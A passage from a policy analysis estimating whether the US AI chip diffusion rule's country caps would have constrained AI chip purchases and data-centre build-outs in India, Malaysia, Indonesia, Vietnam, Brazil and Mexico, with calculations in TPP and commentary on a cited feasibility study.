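Yotta also owns chips outside the pool. In June, Shazhaev (2026) wrote in *Scarcity is driving AI innovation outside Silicon Valley* that Yotta was running more than 16,000 H100s and supplied over half of the IndiaAI Mission's computing power. The second claim fits the 53% share in the table above. The H100s come to about 253 million TPP. If Yotta also installed the 8,192 B200s it has offered the government, it would have about 548 million TPP, or 69% of the allocation. Some of the H100s may have arrived before 2025, which would lower the 69% figure.

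Its next plan is much larger. Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Rubin chips and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Together they would total 9,700 million TPP, more than 12 times the country allocation. Gupta expected delivery between March and June 2027 and said the Rubins would cost $7.5 billion with networking, plus $750 million for construction. He described an order that was not yet firm, so these chips belong with the announced ones. Yotta has also offered 17,000 of Nvidia's B300s in the government's fourth tender, as *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports. The B300 is closely related to the GB300 and has a TPP of about 54,000, so that offer alone would exceed the allocation, although it may overlap with the company's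 other plans.

The largest firm order by an Indian company is smaller but still exceeds the cap. AM Intelligence, founded by the founders of the renewable-energy company Greenko, has placed a binding order for about 9,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs for a site in Hyderabad, with delivery due in the first quarter of 2027 (Business Standard, *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs*, 2026). These chips total 1,260 million TPP, about 1.6 times the cap.

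The same month, the engineering group Larsen & Toubro won a contract to build a B300 cluster for an American AI cloud company. Business Standard's *Larsen & Toubro to build India's largest NVIDIA B300 AI Factory* (2026) values the contract at ₹100 billion to ₹150 billion. Darth Sahara's *Индия строит гигантский кластер из 10 000 Nvidia B300* (2026) puts the cluster at 10,000 chips on a 250-megawatt site. That many chips would total 540 million TPP. India Blooms' *L&T makes big AI push!* (2026) reports that in November the group signed a multi-year deal for additional B300s in Chennai.

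It is unclear who will own the B300s, but they would probably have counted against India's allocation either way. If Larsen & Toubro owns them, it would have needed a licence or validated status. If the American customer owns them, it could have avoided the allocation by becoming a universal validated end user, but then the cluster could have made up at most 7% of its computing power, so the customer would have needed the equivalent of about 143,000 B300s worldwide. A hyperscaler has that many, but a smaller cloud company might not.

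Reliance's campus at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, was announced at 3 gigawatts, which makes it by far the largest Indian plan. It is also the hardest to translate into a number of chips. It would hold about 33 country allocations if filled with H100s and more than 200 if filled with Rubins. Even if Reliance had been validated, it could have filled only about 90 megawatts, or 3% of the campus, with Rubins by the end of 2027. A campus of that size also takes years to build. Reliance has offered the public pool only 1,000 chips through Jio, and that number is a firmer guide to its early demand.

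### The American clouds

Hyperscalers have promised to invest more in India than most Indian companies have promised. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI campus in Visakhapatnam, and in December Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for India over four years. It is hard to work out how many chips either sum would buy, because the money also pays for buildings, power and networks, and Google largely uses its own processors.

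Yotta's figures imply a cost of about $165,000 for each Rubin, including its share of the data centre. If Google spent its money evenly from 2026 and got the same computing power per dollar, it would have installed about 5,100 million TPP by the end of 2027. This is an upper limit, and it is more than six times the country allocation. None of that computing power would have counted against the allocation if Google stayed within its universal percentages.

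The computing power those percentages allowed was growing quickly. According to Business Standard, Amazon said in August 2026 that it would install another 2 million high-end Nvidia chips in 2027 and 2028. If half of them arrive in 2027 and each is only as fast as a B200, 7% of that half would be 2,520 million TPP. Amazon could have added that much computing power in India alone, unless it had already reached its 25% limit for all countries outside Tier 1.

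Including the hyperscalers therefore raises India's total far above 790 million TPP but brings the country no closer to its cap. The cap would still have mattered, because other companies placed orders that would have exceeded it.

### When India would have reached the cap

Because BIS would have counted chips when it licensed them, the date of an order matters more than the date of delivery. Until August 2026, Yotta's H100s and B200s were the only Indian chips that clearly needed ordinary licences, and they totalled at most 548 million TPP. Larsen & Toubro's cluster would have raised the total to 1,088 million on 13 August, and AM Intelligence's order, which *Business Standard* reported on 25 August, would have raised it to 2,348 million.

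The table shows what would have happened with different numbers of national validated end users. It leaves out Yotta's unsigned order, the fourth tender and Jamnagar.

| Companies with validated status | Million TPP left for ordinary licences | Passes 790 million | Passes the doubled cap of 1,580 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,348 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Yotta | 1,800 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
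| AM Intelligence | 1,088 | August 2026 | No |
| Both | 540 | No | No |

On these figures, doubling the allocation would have helped only if AM Intelligence had also passed vetting, and two validated companies would have solved the problem without the doubling. The dates would be the same even if all of Yotta's H100s had arrived before 2025.

These results depend more on Larsen & Toubro. If its American customer had universal status, the B300s would drop out of the calculation. India would then still have passed the basic cap in August 2026 if no companies or only Yotta had been validated, but it would have stayed below the cap if only AM Intelligence had been validated.

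A refused licence would not have reduced the computing power available to Indian users until early 2027, when AM Intelligence expects its Rubin chips. The cap would then have limited Indian-owned computing power for most of the rule's final year.

Yotta's larger plan would have exceeded a second limit, even if the company had validated status. Its 2027 allowance of 5,064 million TPP would have been about half of what it would own after completing the order. Counting its existing chips and the B200s, Yotta could have added about 32,000 Rubins and no GB300s. More vetting capacity in Washington would not have helped, because this limit applied to companies that had already passed vetting.

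It is unclear whether Yotta or AM Intelligence would have passed the review. CSIS noted that four American departments would review each applicant and that companies from Tier 2 countries would face particular scrutiny over Chinese suppliers. Many had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap. Both Indian companies had a strong reason to apply, and the 19 months between the rule's publication and the August 2026 orders would have given them time to do so.

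Much of the computing power at stake would have served foreign customers. The B300s in Chennai are for an American company, and Yotta said that its fourth-tender chips would also serve clients abroad. A cap would have hurt Indian companies that want to sell computing power abroad well before it stopped an Indian university from renting it.

### What held back the public pool

No country cap was in force after May 2025, but India's public chip pool grew more slowly than the government had promised. Suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved chips by mid-2025, according to Outlook Business's *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. First-round suppliers had until 7 August to finish. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reports that Yotta was still waiting for about half of its chips, Jio was buying its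 H200s, and CtrlS had shown purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation.

In February 2026 Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more chips "in the coming weeks", according to PIB (2026), the government's press office. In October the ministry was still running a tender for 10,000 chips.

Price was one reason. The ministry took the lowest bid for each type of chip and required all other suppliers of that type to match it. For a 12-month reservation of one H100, E2E Networks bid ₹130 an hour against a market price of ₹352.50. At that rate, a chip rented for every hour of the year would earn about $13,000. An H100 costs roughly $25,000, so a supplier would need nearly two years of uninterrupted rental to pay for the chip, before electricity, staff or the rest of the server. By the February 2025 deadline for matching the lowest bids, suppliers had committed only about 14,000 of the 18,693 chips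 they had offered, according to Agrawal. The first-round total had recovered to 18,417 by May.

The bigger difficulty was finding users. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government decided to let suppliers sell the computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates until Indian demand picked up.

Official figures show little use of the pool, but they are probably incomplete. By August 2026 the mission had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). About 1,060 chips, less than 3% of the pool, could supply that by running all year. The total probably leaves out the companies that are training Indian language models. Yotta set aside 4,096 H100s for one of them, Sarvam, and those chips alone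 could supply 9.3 million chip-hours in about three months.

Low use and low prices gave suppliers little reason to buy chips for short contracts, since they could not count on customers. Bidders in the fourth tender complained that costs were rising and contracts were too short to justify large investments. The ministry responded by offering to buy five years of computing time from the winners and pass it on to users as they applied. This moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the government.

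Electricity seems to have mattered less for the public pool than for the largest private plans. At Nvidia's ratio of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, AM Intelligence's 9,000 Rubins need about 23 megawatts, a small part of the 200 megawatts it plans to open first. Gupta said Yotta's new chips would go into a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi, but the 50,000 Rubins alone would need about 125 megawatts, and the 45,000 GB300s nearly as much. Yotta would have to find a second site or install the chips in stages.

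Yotta's partner Gorilla Technology, a London company, has been adding chips to Yotta's data centres, according to Rediff's *Gorilla Technology Boosts AI Infrastructure Collaboration With Yotta* (2026). Gorilla's chief executive, Jay Chandan, described the same limits in Business Today's *India's AI ambitions need more than data centres and GPUs* (2026), naming high capital costs, power and dependence on imported chips as the main obstacles to growth.

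## Malaysia, with Indonesia and Vietnam: foreign tenants and local buyers

Malaysia offers the strongest case of any developing country that a cap would have stopped chips from arriving, though most of those chips would have served customers abroad. Local companies in Indonesia and Vietnam placed much smaller orders, which would have fitted easily within the country allocation.

CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia more than any other country. It relied on SemiAnalysis data showing Malaysian data-centre capacity rising from 100 megawatts in 2023 to a projected total of about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, which would make Malaysia the third-largest data-centre location, after the United States and China. Developers were designing nearly half of the 2027 capacity for Nvidia's newest chips, with up to 130 kilowatts of equipment per rack. That half could hold about 19 times one country's allocation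 if filled with H100s, or about 50 times if filled with GB300s.

Much of this demand came from Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they were straining its land, water and electricity. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, gained about $35 billion of investment as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The investors included Amazon and Microsoft as well as the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba.

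### What Malaysia had built by late 2026

According to energy ministry figures reported by Bernama, the state news agency, by March 2026 the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), was supplying 36 data centres with a planned capacity of about 4.5 gigawatts. Another 23, with 3.8 gigawatts, were under construction. By that measure, Malaysia had passed the 2027 projection more than a year early.

But the centres were using less than a quarter of the power their connections could supply. They drew 1.05 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026 (The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026)). In September, the Energy Commission said data centres accounted for 9.28% of total electricity consumption (The Star's *Data centres account for 9.28% of total electricity consumption* (2026)). The ministry expects national demand to peak at 21.3 gigawatts this year. If average demand is about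 three-quarters of that, data centres were drawing roughly 1.5 gigawatts by September.

Just before the rule appeared, data centres were already using far less power than their grid connections allowed, drawing 248 megawatts out of 1.7 gigawatts connected. TNB's managers expected use to reach 60% to 70% of connected capacity by the end of 2024, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). That would have been at least a gigawatt, a level the centres reached more than a year late. A finished grid connection is better evidence of demand than a press release, but it's still a poor guide to how many chips are running.

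Malaysia could easily have exceeded the cap, even judging by the electricity its data centres actually used. Their load rose from 485 megawatts in March 2025 to 1,054 a year later, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia's utility demand*. A full country allocation would need about 91 megawatts if all the chips were H100s, or 34 if they were GB300s. Malaysia would therefore have installed more than its allocation in a single year if H100s had accounted for more than 16% of the increase, or GB300s for more than 6%.

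If AI chips accounted for half of the increase, close to their share of SemiAnalysis's 2027 projection, Malaysia would have added about 156,000 H100s, or three allocations. If the chips were GB300s, it would have added about eight allocations. The actual share is uncertain because data centres also run ordinary servers for websites, video and business software.

### What the import figures can show

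Trade statistics also support this, though they are harder to interpret. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Imports in April alone were $2.74 billion. *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (TrendForce, 2025) takes these figures from Taiwanese government data that a user posted on X.

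If the four months of imports had consisted entirely of AI chips for Malaysian data centres, they would have been worth five or six allocations, at $1 billion to $1.25 billion each.

They almost certainly did not. Tom's Hardware notes that the customs codes cannot distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. Some of the equipment may also have gone to Malaysian factories for assembly or directly to other countries, possibly including China. The rule exempted imports for assembly and onward shipment, so much of this trade might never have counted against the cap. The surge may also have come from buyers rushing to import before the rule's compliance date of 15 May.

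Still, AI chips that stayed in Malaysia would have needed to make up only a fifth of the $6.45 billion to equal a full allocation. It is unclear whether BIS would have counted them. The rule tied the country total to licences, which shipments did not need before exporters had to comply in May. Patel and colleagues expected shipments after 13 January to count anyway, though they wondered how anyone would report them. If they were right, Malaysia might have used up its allocation before any company had to apply for a licence.

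### Who would have owned the chips

A cap on ordinary licences would have affected Malaysia's projects very differently depending on who owned the chips.

| Owner or user | Planned scale | Route under the rule | Would the chips have used the allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTL | $4.3 billion with Nvidia | National validated end user, or ordinary licences | Only without validated status |
| Oracle | $6.5 billion | Universal validated end user up to 7% of its computing power, or national validated status | Only if it needed ordinary licences |
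| Microsoft | Close to its 7% limit | Universal validated end user | No |
| Amazon and Google | Several billion dollars each | Universal validated end user | No |
| Cloud companies serving ByteDance | Up to 628 megawatts by 2027 | Depends on each cloud company's parent and vetting | Yes, unless validated |
| ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba as owner | Any | None | No, because they could not import the chips |

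YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, agreed with Nvidia to build supercomputers and an AI cloud. If YTL had spent the project's full $4.3 billion budget on clusters at the prices Patel and colleagues gave, it could have bought about 3,400 million TPP, more than four times one country's allocation. This is an upper limit because the budget also covers facilities. As a national validated end user, YTL could have had about 4,270 million TPP by the end of 2026, enough for the whole project. Without that status, the project alone would have exceeded Malaysia's allocation, even if the government had secured the doubled cap.

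YTL also rents space to other companies. Business Today's *Malaysia's Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026) reports that its utility arm, YTL Power, had 150 megawatts of data centres running and fully used by mid-2026. It adds that another 200 megawatts were due by June 2027 and that YTL Power had land for a further gigawatt. If YTL filled all 350 megawatts with its own GB300s, it would have about 8,100 million TPP, well over even a validated company's limit for 2027. But tenants often bring their own chips. Focus Malaysia reports that demand from Western operators led YTL to double its planned capacity at Kulai, in Johor, to 1.2 gigawatts. An American tenant with universal status could have filled its part of the site without using YTL's or Malaysia's allowance.

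Oracle, an American cloud company, faced a different limit, the 7% cap for a single Tier 2 country. CSIS thought its planned $6.5 billion investment would probably take it past that cap, and Patel and colleagues judged that it would go far over. If Oracle had spent the whole sum on computing equipment, it would have needed about $93 billion of comparable equipment worldwide to stay within 7%.

Oracle had ways around this. CSIS noted that it could in theory have expanded in Tier 1 countries until Malaysia's share fell below 7%, although that would have required large new investments. Oracle has since built very large sites in the United States for OpenAI, so a comparison based on its size in January 2025 probably exaggerates the problem. It could instead have applied to be a national validated end user in Malaysia. The 2027 allowance of 5,064 million TPP is close to the 5,200 million that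 Oracle's $6.5 billion would buy at Patel and colleagues' prices, and part of that money would have gone on buildings rather than chips.

The other American cloud companies had more room, but it was limited. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's Malaysian plans would bring it to the 7% limit, leaving it unable to rent space that other companies might give up. CSIS expected data-centre owners with empty racks to turn to tenants like Microsoft. With Oracle over its limit and Microsoft at it, Malaysian owners would have depended mainly on Amazon, Google and smaller allied companies, each with its own limit.

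### ByteDance and the chips it could not own

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was the most important foreign user. CSIS expected it to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027. DayOne, a Singapore-based developer and once the international arm of the Chinese company GDS, was adding 415 megawatts by 2026, much of it for ByteDance. These figures overlap, so they can't be added.

The 2023 controls on Chinese-owned companies already barred ByteDance from buying advanced American chips for these buildings without a licence. It could still rent a building, fill it with ordinary servers, or rent AI chips from a company allowed to own them. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad from cloud providers without restriction.

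If AI chips filled all 628 megawatts, the site could hold about 345,000 H100s, or seven country allocations. No national validated end user could have owned that many, since the limit in 2027 was about 320,000, so several cloud companies would have had to split the chips among them. Companies without validated status would have competed for Malaysia's allocation, and validated companies would have had to give BIS a list of their customers.

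The rule would still have let ByteDance rent chips for most purposes. According to Patel and colleagues, American officials wanted Chinese companies to depend on American clouds, because Washington could cut them off later. The cap would have worked indirectly, by limiting how many chips smaller clouds could own and rent out. ByteDance might have paid more, moved to an American cloud or rented in another country.

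The November 2026 rules target this business directly. A data centre may supply a Chinese-owned customer with up to 12 million TPP without a licence. That equals 200 GB300s, which would need about half a megawatt of power. For ByteDance's Malaysian plans, the current rules are much stricter than the diffusion rule would have been.

Malaysian landlords might still have protected their rent by finding other tenants. Focus Malaysia described a shift towards Western operators by mid-2026, and YTL Power filled its existing space. The cap would have caused the most damage if ByteDance's suppliers had lost access to chips faster than Western companies arrived to take the space.

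### Whose demand was it?

ByteDance's use of Malaysian data centres is hosted demand, because the machines are in Malaysia but the customer and most of its users are elsewhere. When a Malaysian bank or university rents chips, that is domestic demand. BIS did not distinguish between the two when it set the country allocation.

Losing foreign tenants can still hurt the country that hosts their data centres. YTL Power's data centres earned 244 million ringgit before tax (about $60 million) in the quarter to June 2026, around 35% of the group's pre-tax profit, according to RHB Research's figures in Business Today. The electricity utility TNB sold 9% more power in the first half of the year, and 14% more to commercial customers, a category that includes data centres. Building and maintaining data centres also gives local contractors work, and engineers may gain skills they can use elsewhere.

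The losses would have been worst for companies that had already built for AI. CSIS explains that developers usually borrow heavily and need tenants quickly to pay the interest. A building with liquid cooling and 130-kilowatt racks costs more than an ordinary data centre, and filling it with older chips would waste much of that investment. A company that waited a few months for validated status could have been unable to make its loan payments, even if Washington eventually approved it.

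Malaysians disagree about how much the industry benefits Malaysia. Ng Sze Han, the official responsible for investment in Selangor, the country's richest state, told Reuters that data centres had historically brought "limited spillover to the local economy". Selangor now wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling. Ng had a reason to play down the existing benefits while negotiating for more local content, but not by too much, because Selangor is also trying to attract these projects.

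The burden on local people is easier to measure. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. At that rate, the 628 megawatts of data centres expected for ByteDance would use as much electricity as about 276,000 households. Residents of southern Johor protested against a data-centre complex in February 2026, and in April the opposition Socialist Party accused Selangor of putting corporations ahead of communities.

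On this evidence, the cap would have harmed Malaysia mainly by reducing its income from renting space and selling electricity to foreign tenants. Most Malaysians who wanted to use AI could still have used models over the internet, rented chips from a hyperscaler or bought up to 1,700 H100s under the low-volume exemption. Treating the loss of that export business as a loss of domestic AI access would greatly overstate how many chips Malaysians needed.

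Foreign tenants could still have crowded out local buyers, because the rule reserved none of the allocation for local use. CSIS expected governments to respond by steering the allocation towards national projects. A government that controls planning permission and electricity supply can influence which projects go ahead.

CSIS also objected to the assumption that most Tier 2 countries needed little computing power because few would ever compete at the frontier. It argued that telling a country it was never likely to win is different from telling it that it may not try. This is a reasonable complaint about how Washington treated its partners, but it doesn't show that Malaysia had a domestic AI project that would have needed more chips than the rule allowed.

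### What limited building in Johor

No country cap was in force after May 2025. Developers in Johor still had to find electricity, water and tenants, but those constraints did not keep Malaysia near the 50,000 H100s that the cap would have allowed.

TNB cut the time to connect a data centre from 36 months to as little as 12, and had completed 33 projects under the faster scheme by March 2026 (The Star's *TNB's RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026)). In October it promised to connect every approved centre within a year (The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid within one year* (2026)). Operating centres were using less than a quarter of their connection capacity in early 2026, so a shortage of connections cannot explain why they had not installed more chips, at least nationally.

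The contracts also discourage companies from reserving electricity they don't need. *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth* reports that data centres have "take-or-pay" terms for the first five years, so they pay for an agreed minimum even if they use less. A developer who connects too early must therefore pay for electricity as well as interest on an empty building.

Generation could become a tighter limit later. TNB has signed supply agreements for 8.3 gigawatts of data centres, equal to 39% of the peak demand expected for 2026, and is discussing another 10 gigawatts. The energy ministry expects peak demand to reach 33.5 gigawatts by 2035, with data centres using up to 31% of all electricity. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that their share in Johor could be about 40% (reported in Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). DayOne and a TNB subsidiary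 are exploring up to 1.5 gigawatts of generation at a planned site in Selangor (Telecompaper, *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*). Most of this pressure would come after 2027, the last year for which BIS had set a cap.

Johor has been stricter about water. The operators of its 19 working data centres originally asked for 73.1 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21.3 million, or 29%, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). The approved amount is about 1% of the treated water the state produces, as Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) also reports. In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of especially water-intensive data centres, which could need as much as 50 million litres a day.

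All 19 centres opened despite receiving less water than they wanted. Water rules therefore seem to have affected how companies cool their buildings more than whether they build them. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that it uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed cooling system that reuses its water. These systems may cost more, and a site that cannot use them may never get approval.

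Since April 2024, a committee of 20 agencies in Johor has reviewed data centres' electricity and water needs before developers can apply for planning permission. Other states may have been less careful. In October 2026 a federal minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, warned parliament that authorities sometimes approved data centres without considering how much water was available (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

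Peninsular Malaysia's average base electricity tariff also rose by about 14% in July 2025, to 45.4 sen per kilowatt-hour. An H100 that runs all year, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 16,000 kilowatt-hours. At the new average tariff this costs around $1,800, a little over $200 more than before. Data centres pay different rates depending on their connection, but an extra $200 a year would rarely stop a company from buying a $25,000 chip. The increase matters more to a landlord competing with landlords in Thailand or Indonesia for a tenant that needs hundreds of megawatts.

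Malaysia added its own chip control in July 2025, two months after Washington dropped the diffusion rule. Anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, now needs a permit and must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. The government was responding to concern that traders were sending chips on to China. The requirement doesn't restrict imports for use in Malaysia, so it should affect trading companies more than data centres. A cloud company might still hesitate to install chips in Malaysia if it expects to move them to another country after a few years.

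Projects can also take longer than developers expect. JLL, a property consultancy, estimates that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025. It names grid connections, equipment and objections from residents among the causes. JLL still expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold, to 7 gigawatts, if developers complete everything they have planned. That implies a starting capacity of about 875 megawatts in mid-2026.

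### Indonesia: a local order for a Chinese customer

An order by a local company can still represent foreign demand. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telephone company, had bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 2,304 chips in total, for about $100 million. Indosat's customer for them was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

These chips total about 92 million TPP, or 12% of Indonesia's allocation. That is more than three times the annual low-volume exemption, so even if Indosat had spread the purchase over 2025, 2026 and 2027, it would have needed an ordinary licence for at least part of the order. BIS would also have had to decide whether Indosat had a Chinese parent, since Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong jointly control the company. If BIS had decided that it did, Indosat could not have used either the exemption or the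 country allocation.

Indosat had already announced a $200 million AI centre with Nvidia in 2024. At Patel and colleagues' prices, $200 million would buy at most a fifth of a country's chip allocation. Indosat could have completed both projects and left about two-thirds of Indonesia's allocation for other companies.

The largest Indonesian plans again belong to landlords. BDx, a data-centre company, has finished the first phase of a campus at Jatiluhur, in West Java, that could grow to 500 megawatts. CSIS reports that the campus's racks can support up to 120 kilowatts each. If filled with GB300s, the finished campus would hold nearly 15 country allocations. As with the Johor sites, this is uncertain because BDx's tenants would decide how many AI chips to install and who would own them.

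Tencent has separately promised to spend $500 million on a third Indonesian data centre by 2030. Like ByteDance, it could not have owned advanced chips there, so its plan is evidence of demand for cloud services in Indonesia, but not evidence that the cap would have blocked any chips.

### Vietnam: orders near the low-volume limit

Vietnam's best-known buyer is the local technology company FPT, which announced a $200 million AI project with Nvidia in 2024. It built one machine in Vietnam and another in Japan. Both appear in the June 2025 TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The core counts listed there imply that each machine has about 1,000 Nvidia chips.

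| Purchase or plan | Approximate chips | Million TPP | Multiple of the annual exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPT in Vietnam | 1,000 H100s | 16 | 0.6 |
| FPT in Vietnam and Japan | 2,000 H100s or H200s | 32 | 1.2 |
| Indosat for INF Tech | 2,304 GB200s | 92 | 3.4 |
| A $200 million project, as an upper limit | 4,000 GB200s | 160 | 5.9 |

FPT's Vietnamese machine would have fitted within the low-volume exemption and equalled only 2% of Vietnam's allocation. The exemption's limit applied to the parent company, so FPT would have exceeded it by buying the chips for both machines in the same year. FPT could have avoided this by buying some of the chips in December and the rest in January. But it opened both sites around the time the rule appeared, so many of the chips had probably arrived too early to count.

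FPT could probably also have met the condition that excluded distributors, because a company ordering 1,000 chips can usually buy directly from a server manufacturer. A start-up or university that depended on a local reseller could have rented computing time from FPT instead, if the price was reasonable and its data could leave its premises.

Before 2025, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Vietnam, but not to Malaysia or Indonesia. Once BIS had corrected an apparent drafting error in the diffusion rule, a buyer of FPT's size would no longer have had to go through that licensing process. The older licensing rules are now back in force, so a Vietnamese company that wants 500 H100s faces more paperwork than BIS intended under the diffusion rule.

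In April 2025 Viettel, a telecommunications company owned by Vietnam's defence ministry, began building a 140-megawatt data centre near Ho Chi Minh City. If the site held only H100s, it would hold about one and a half times a country's allocation. A telephone company also needs many ordinary servers, so the number of AI chips will probably be much lower. To fill the site with AI chips, Viettel would have needed validated status, and American reviewers would have looked closely at its military ownership.

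## Brazil and Mexico: small public orders and very large private plans

Developers in Brazil have proposed data-centre campuses measured in gigawatts, while the Brazilian and Mexican governments have each planned one large public supercomputer. The rule's country allocation was more than large enough for the public machines. It could have limited the private campuses, but most have no named tenant. The one with a firm tenant belongs to a Chinese company that could not have used the allocation.

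### The cost of training one national model

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) examines whether Brazil or Mexico could train a useful language model without trying to match frontier models. It concludes that export controls were not the bottleneck. That conclusion is sound for the case studied, although several of the numbers behind it are wrong.

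The study's benchmark is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24 operations to train. The researchers compared four clusters that could do the same work, using either H100s or older A100s and running for either 90 or 150 days. Each cluster had to stay within 50,000 chips, 10 megawatts and $52 million. The power limit is roughly what an urban site can draw without a high-voltage connection. The budget, which had to cover the equipment and a year's electricity, matches the first-year investment in a Mexican programme to extend internet access.

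The researchers calculated the number of chips by dividing the total operations by the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of one chip, and 0.552, the share of peak speed they expected a real training run to reach. They priced an H100 at $33,000 and an A100 at $12,000, added 30% for the rest of the equipment, and then applied Brazil's 16% import duty. Mexico charges no duty on these chips.

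The published totals are $8 million to $14 million for H100s and $19 million to $32 million for A100s. The table compares the published hardware costs with the results of the study's own formulas.

| Cluster | Chips | Published cost, Brazil and Mexico | Recalculated, Brazil | Recalculated, Mexico | Share of one owner's annual low-volume exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 349 | $13.8 million in both | $17.4 million | $15.0 million | 21% |
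| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.3 million in both | $10.5 million | $9.0 million | 12% |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32 million in both | $40.5 million | $34.9 million | 42% |
| A100, 150 days | 1,344 | $19 million in both | $24.3 million | $21.0 million | 25% |

According to the study, a 150-day run needs about 350 H100s, but that is the number for a 90-day run. A 150-day run needs only 210, which matches its published cost. All the published costs fit an equipment overhead of 20%, not the stated 30%. They also leave out the Brazilian duty. Brazil comes out slightly cheaper than Mexico in all four cases, even though, according to the text, the duty adds several million dollars to the larger projects.

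The electricity figures have a similar problem. The study reports that a longer schedule cuts total consumption, to about 0.3 gigawatt-hours for the 150-day H100 run, but its own formula gives about 0.89 gigawatt-hours for both H100 runs, because the longer run uses fewer chips for more time. A longer run does reduce the number of chips to buy and the power needed at any moment. It lowers the A100 cluster's load from 1.5 megawatts to about 0.9, just under the 1 megawatt at which the researchers expected permits and grid upgrades to start slowing a project.

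None of these corrections would push a cluster past the study's limits. The study's assumptions about chip speed raise a more serious doubt. It uses the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers but the A100's on 16-bit numbers, and assumes that both chips reach 55% of their peak. That rate comes from estimates published in 2022, before developers had H100s to train on. If both chips instead ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, a 90-day run would need about 975 H100s or 3,090 A100s.

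The H100 cluster would then cost about $42 million in Mexico and $49 million in Brazil, close to the study's budget limit. The A100 cluster would be over the limit, at $48 million in Mexico and $56 million in Brazil. The cluster of older A100 chips would cost only about 15% more than the H100 cluster, so the study's finding that the choice of chip determines whether a country can afford a model depends heavily on the 8-bit assumption.

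The study's finding about export controls becomes stronger. Either cluster would total about 15 million TPP, or 57% of what one owner could import in a year under the low-volume exemption. A Brazilian university would have spent its $52 million before it needed a licence. The study also understates the room for older chips, because it treats the national cap as 50,000 chips of any type when the allocation would have covered about 158,000 A100s.

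One training run may understate a country's needs. Developers run many smaller experiments before a full training run, and sometimes have to repeat the full run. Several universities and companies may each want a cluster. But the allocation would have held around 50 clusters of 975 H100s, so even a dozen national projects of that size would have left most of it free.

Running the finished model could take far more computing than training it. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 performs roughly 74 billion operations for each token, a word or part of a word. If 100 million Brazilians each used 5,000 tokens a day, the model would perform as many operations every 81 days as its entire training took. At the same 40% rate, that would require about 1,100 H100s running continuously, and probably more in practice because chips are often used less efficiently for answering users than for training.

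That number is still small, but AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can use many more tokens than a person chatting. If average use rose a hundredfold, Brazil would need about 108,000 H100s, more than twice its allocation. Some of those chips could have been abroad, since the rule did not limit the use of models running in other countries. But *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models* does not estimate this kind of demand, so it cannot show that a country with heavy AI use would have stayed below the cap.

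### Mexico's Coatlicue

Mexico's public supercomputer, Coatlicue, is much larger than any cluster in the study. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government announced it on 26 November 2025. The science ministry's *Comunicado 48/2025* (2025) lists 14,480 graphics processors, a speed of 314 petaflops and a budget of about 6 billion pesos, which SpaceDaily converts to $326.6 million. According to SpaceDaily, Latin America's most powerful existing machine is Brazil's Pegaso, at 42 petaflops.

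The announcement does not name a chip, and the machine's TPP depends heavily on which one it uses. The next table shows the total for several possible chips. The costs of the A100s and H100s use the prices in Malagon and colleagues, $12,000 and $33,000, which cover only the chips. The other costs use the prices given earlier, which include at least some of the surrounding equipment.

| If all 14,480 chips were | Million TPP | Share of the country allocation | Approximate cost |
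|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 72 | 9% | $174 million |
| H100s | 229 | 29% | $478 million |
| GB200s | 579 | 73% | $724 million |
| GB300s | 869 | 110% | $1.1 billion |
| Rubins | 2,027 | 257% | $2.2 billion |

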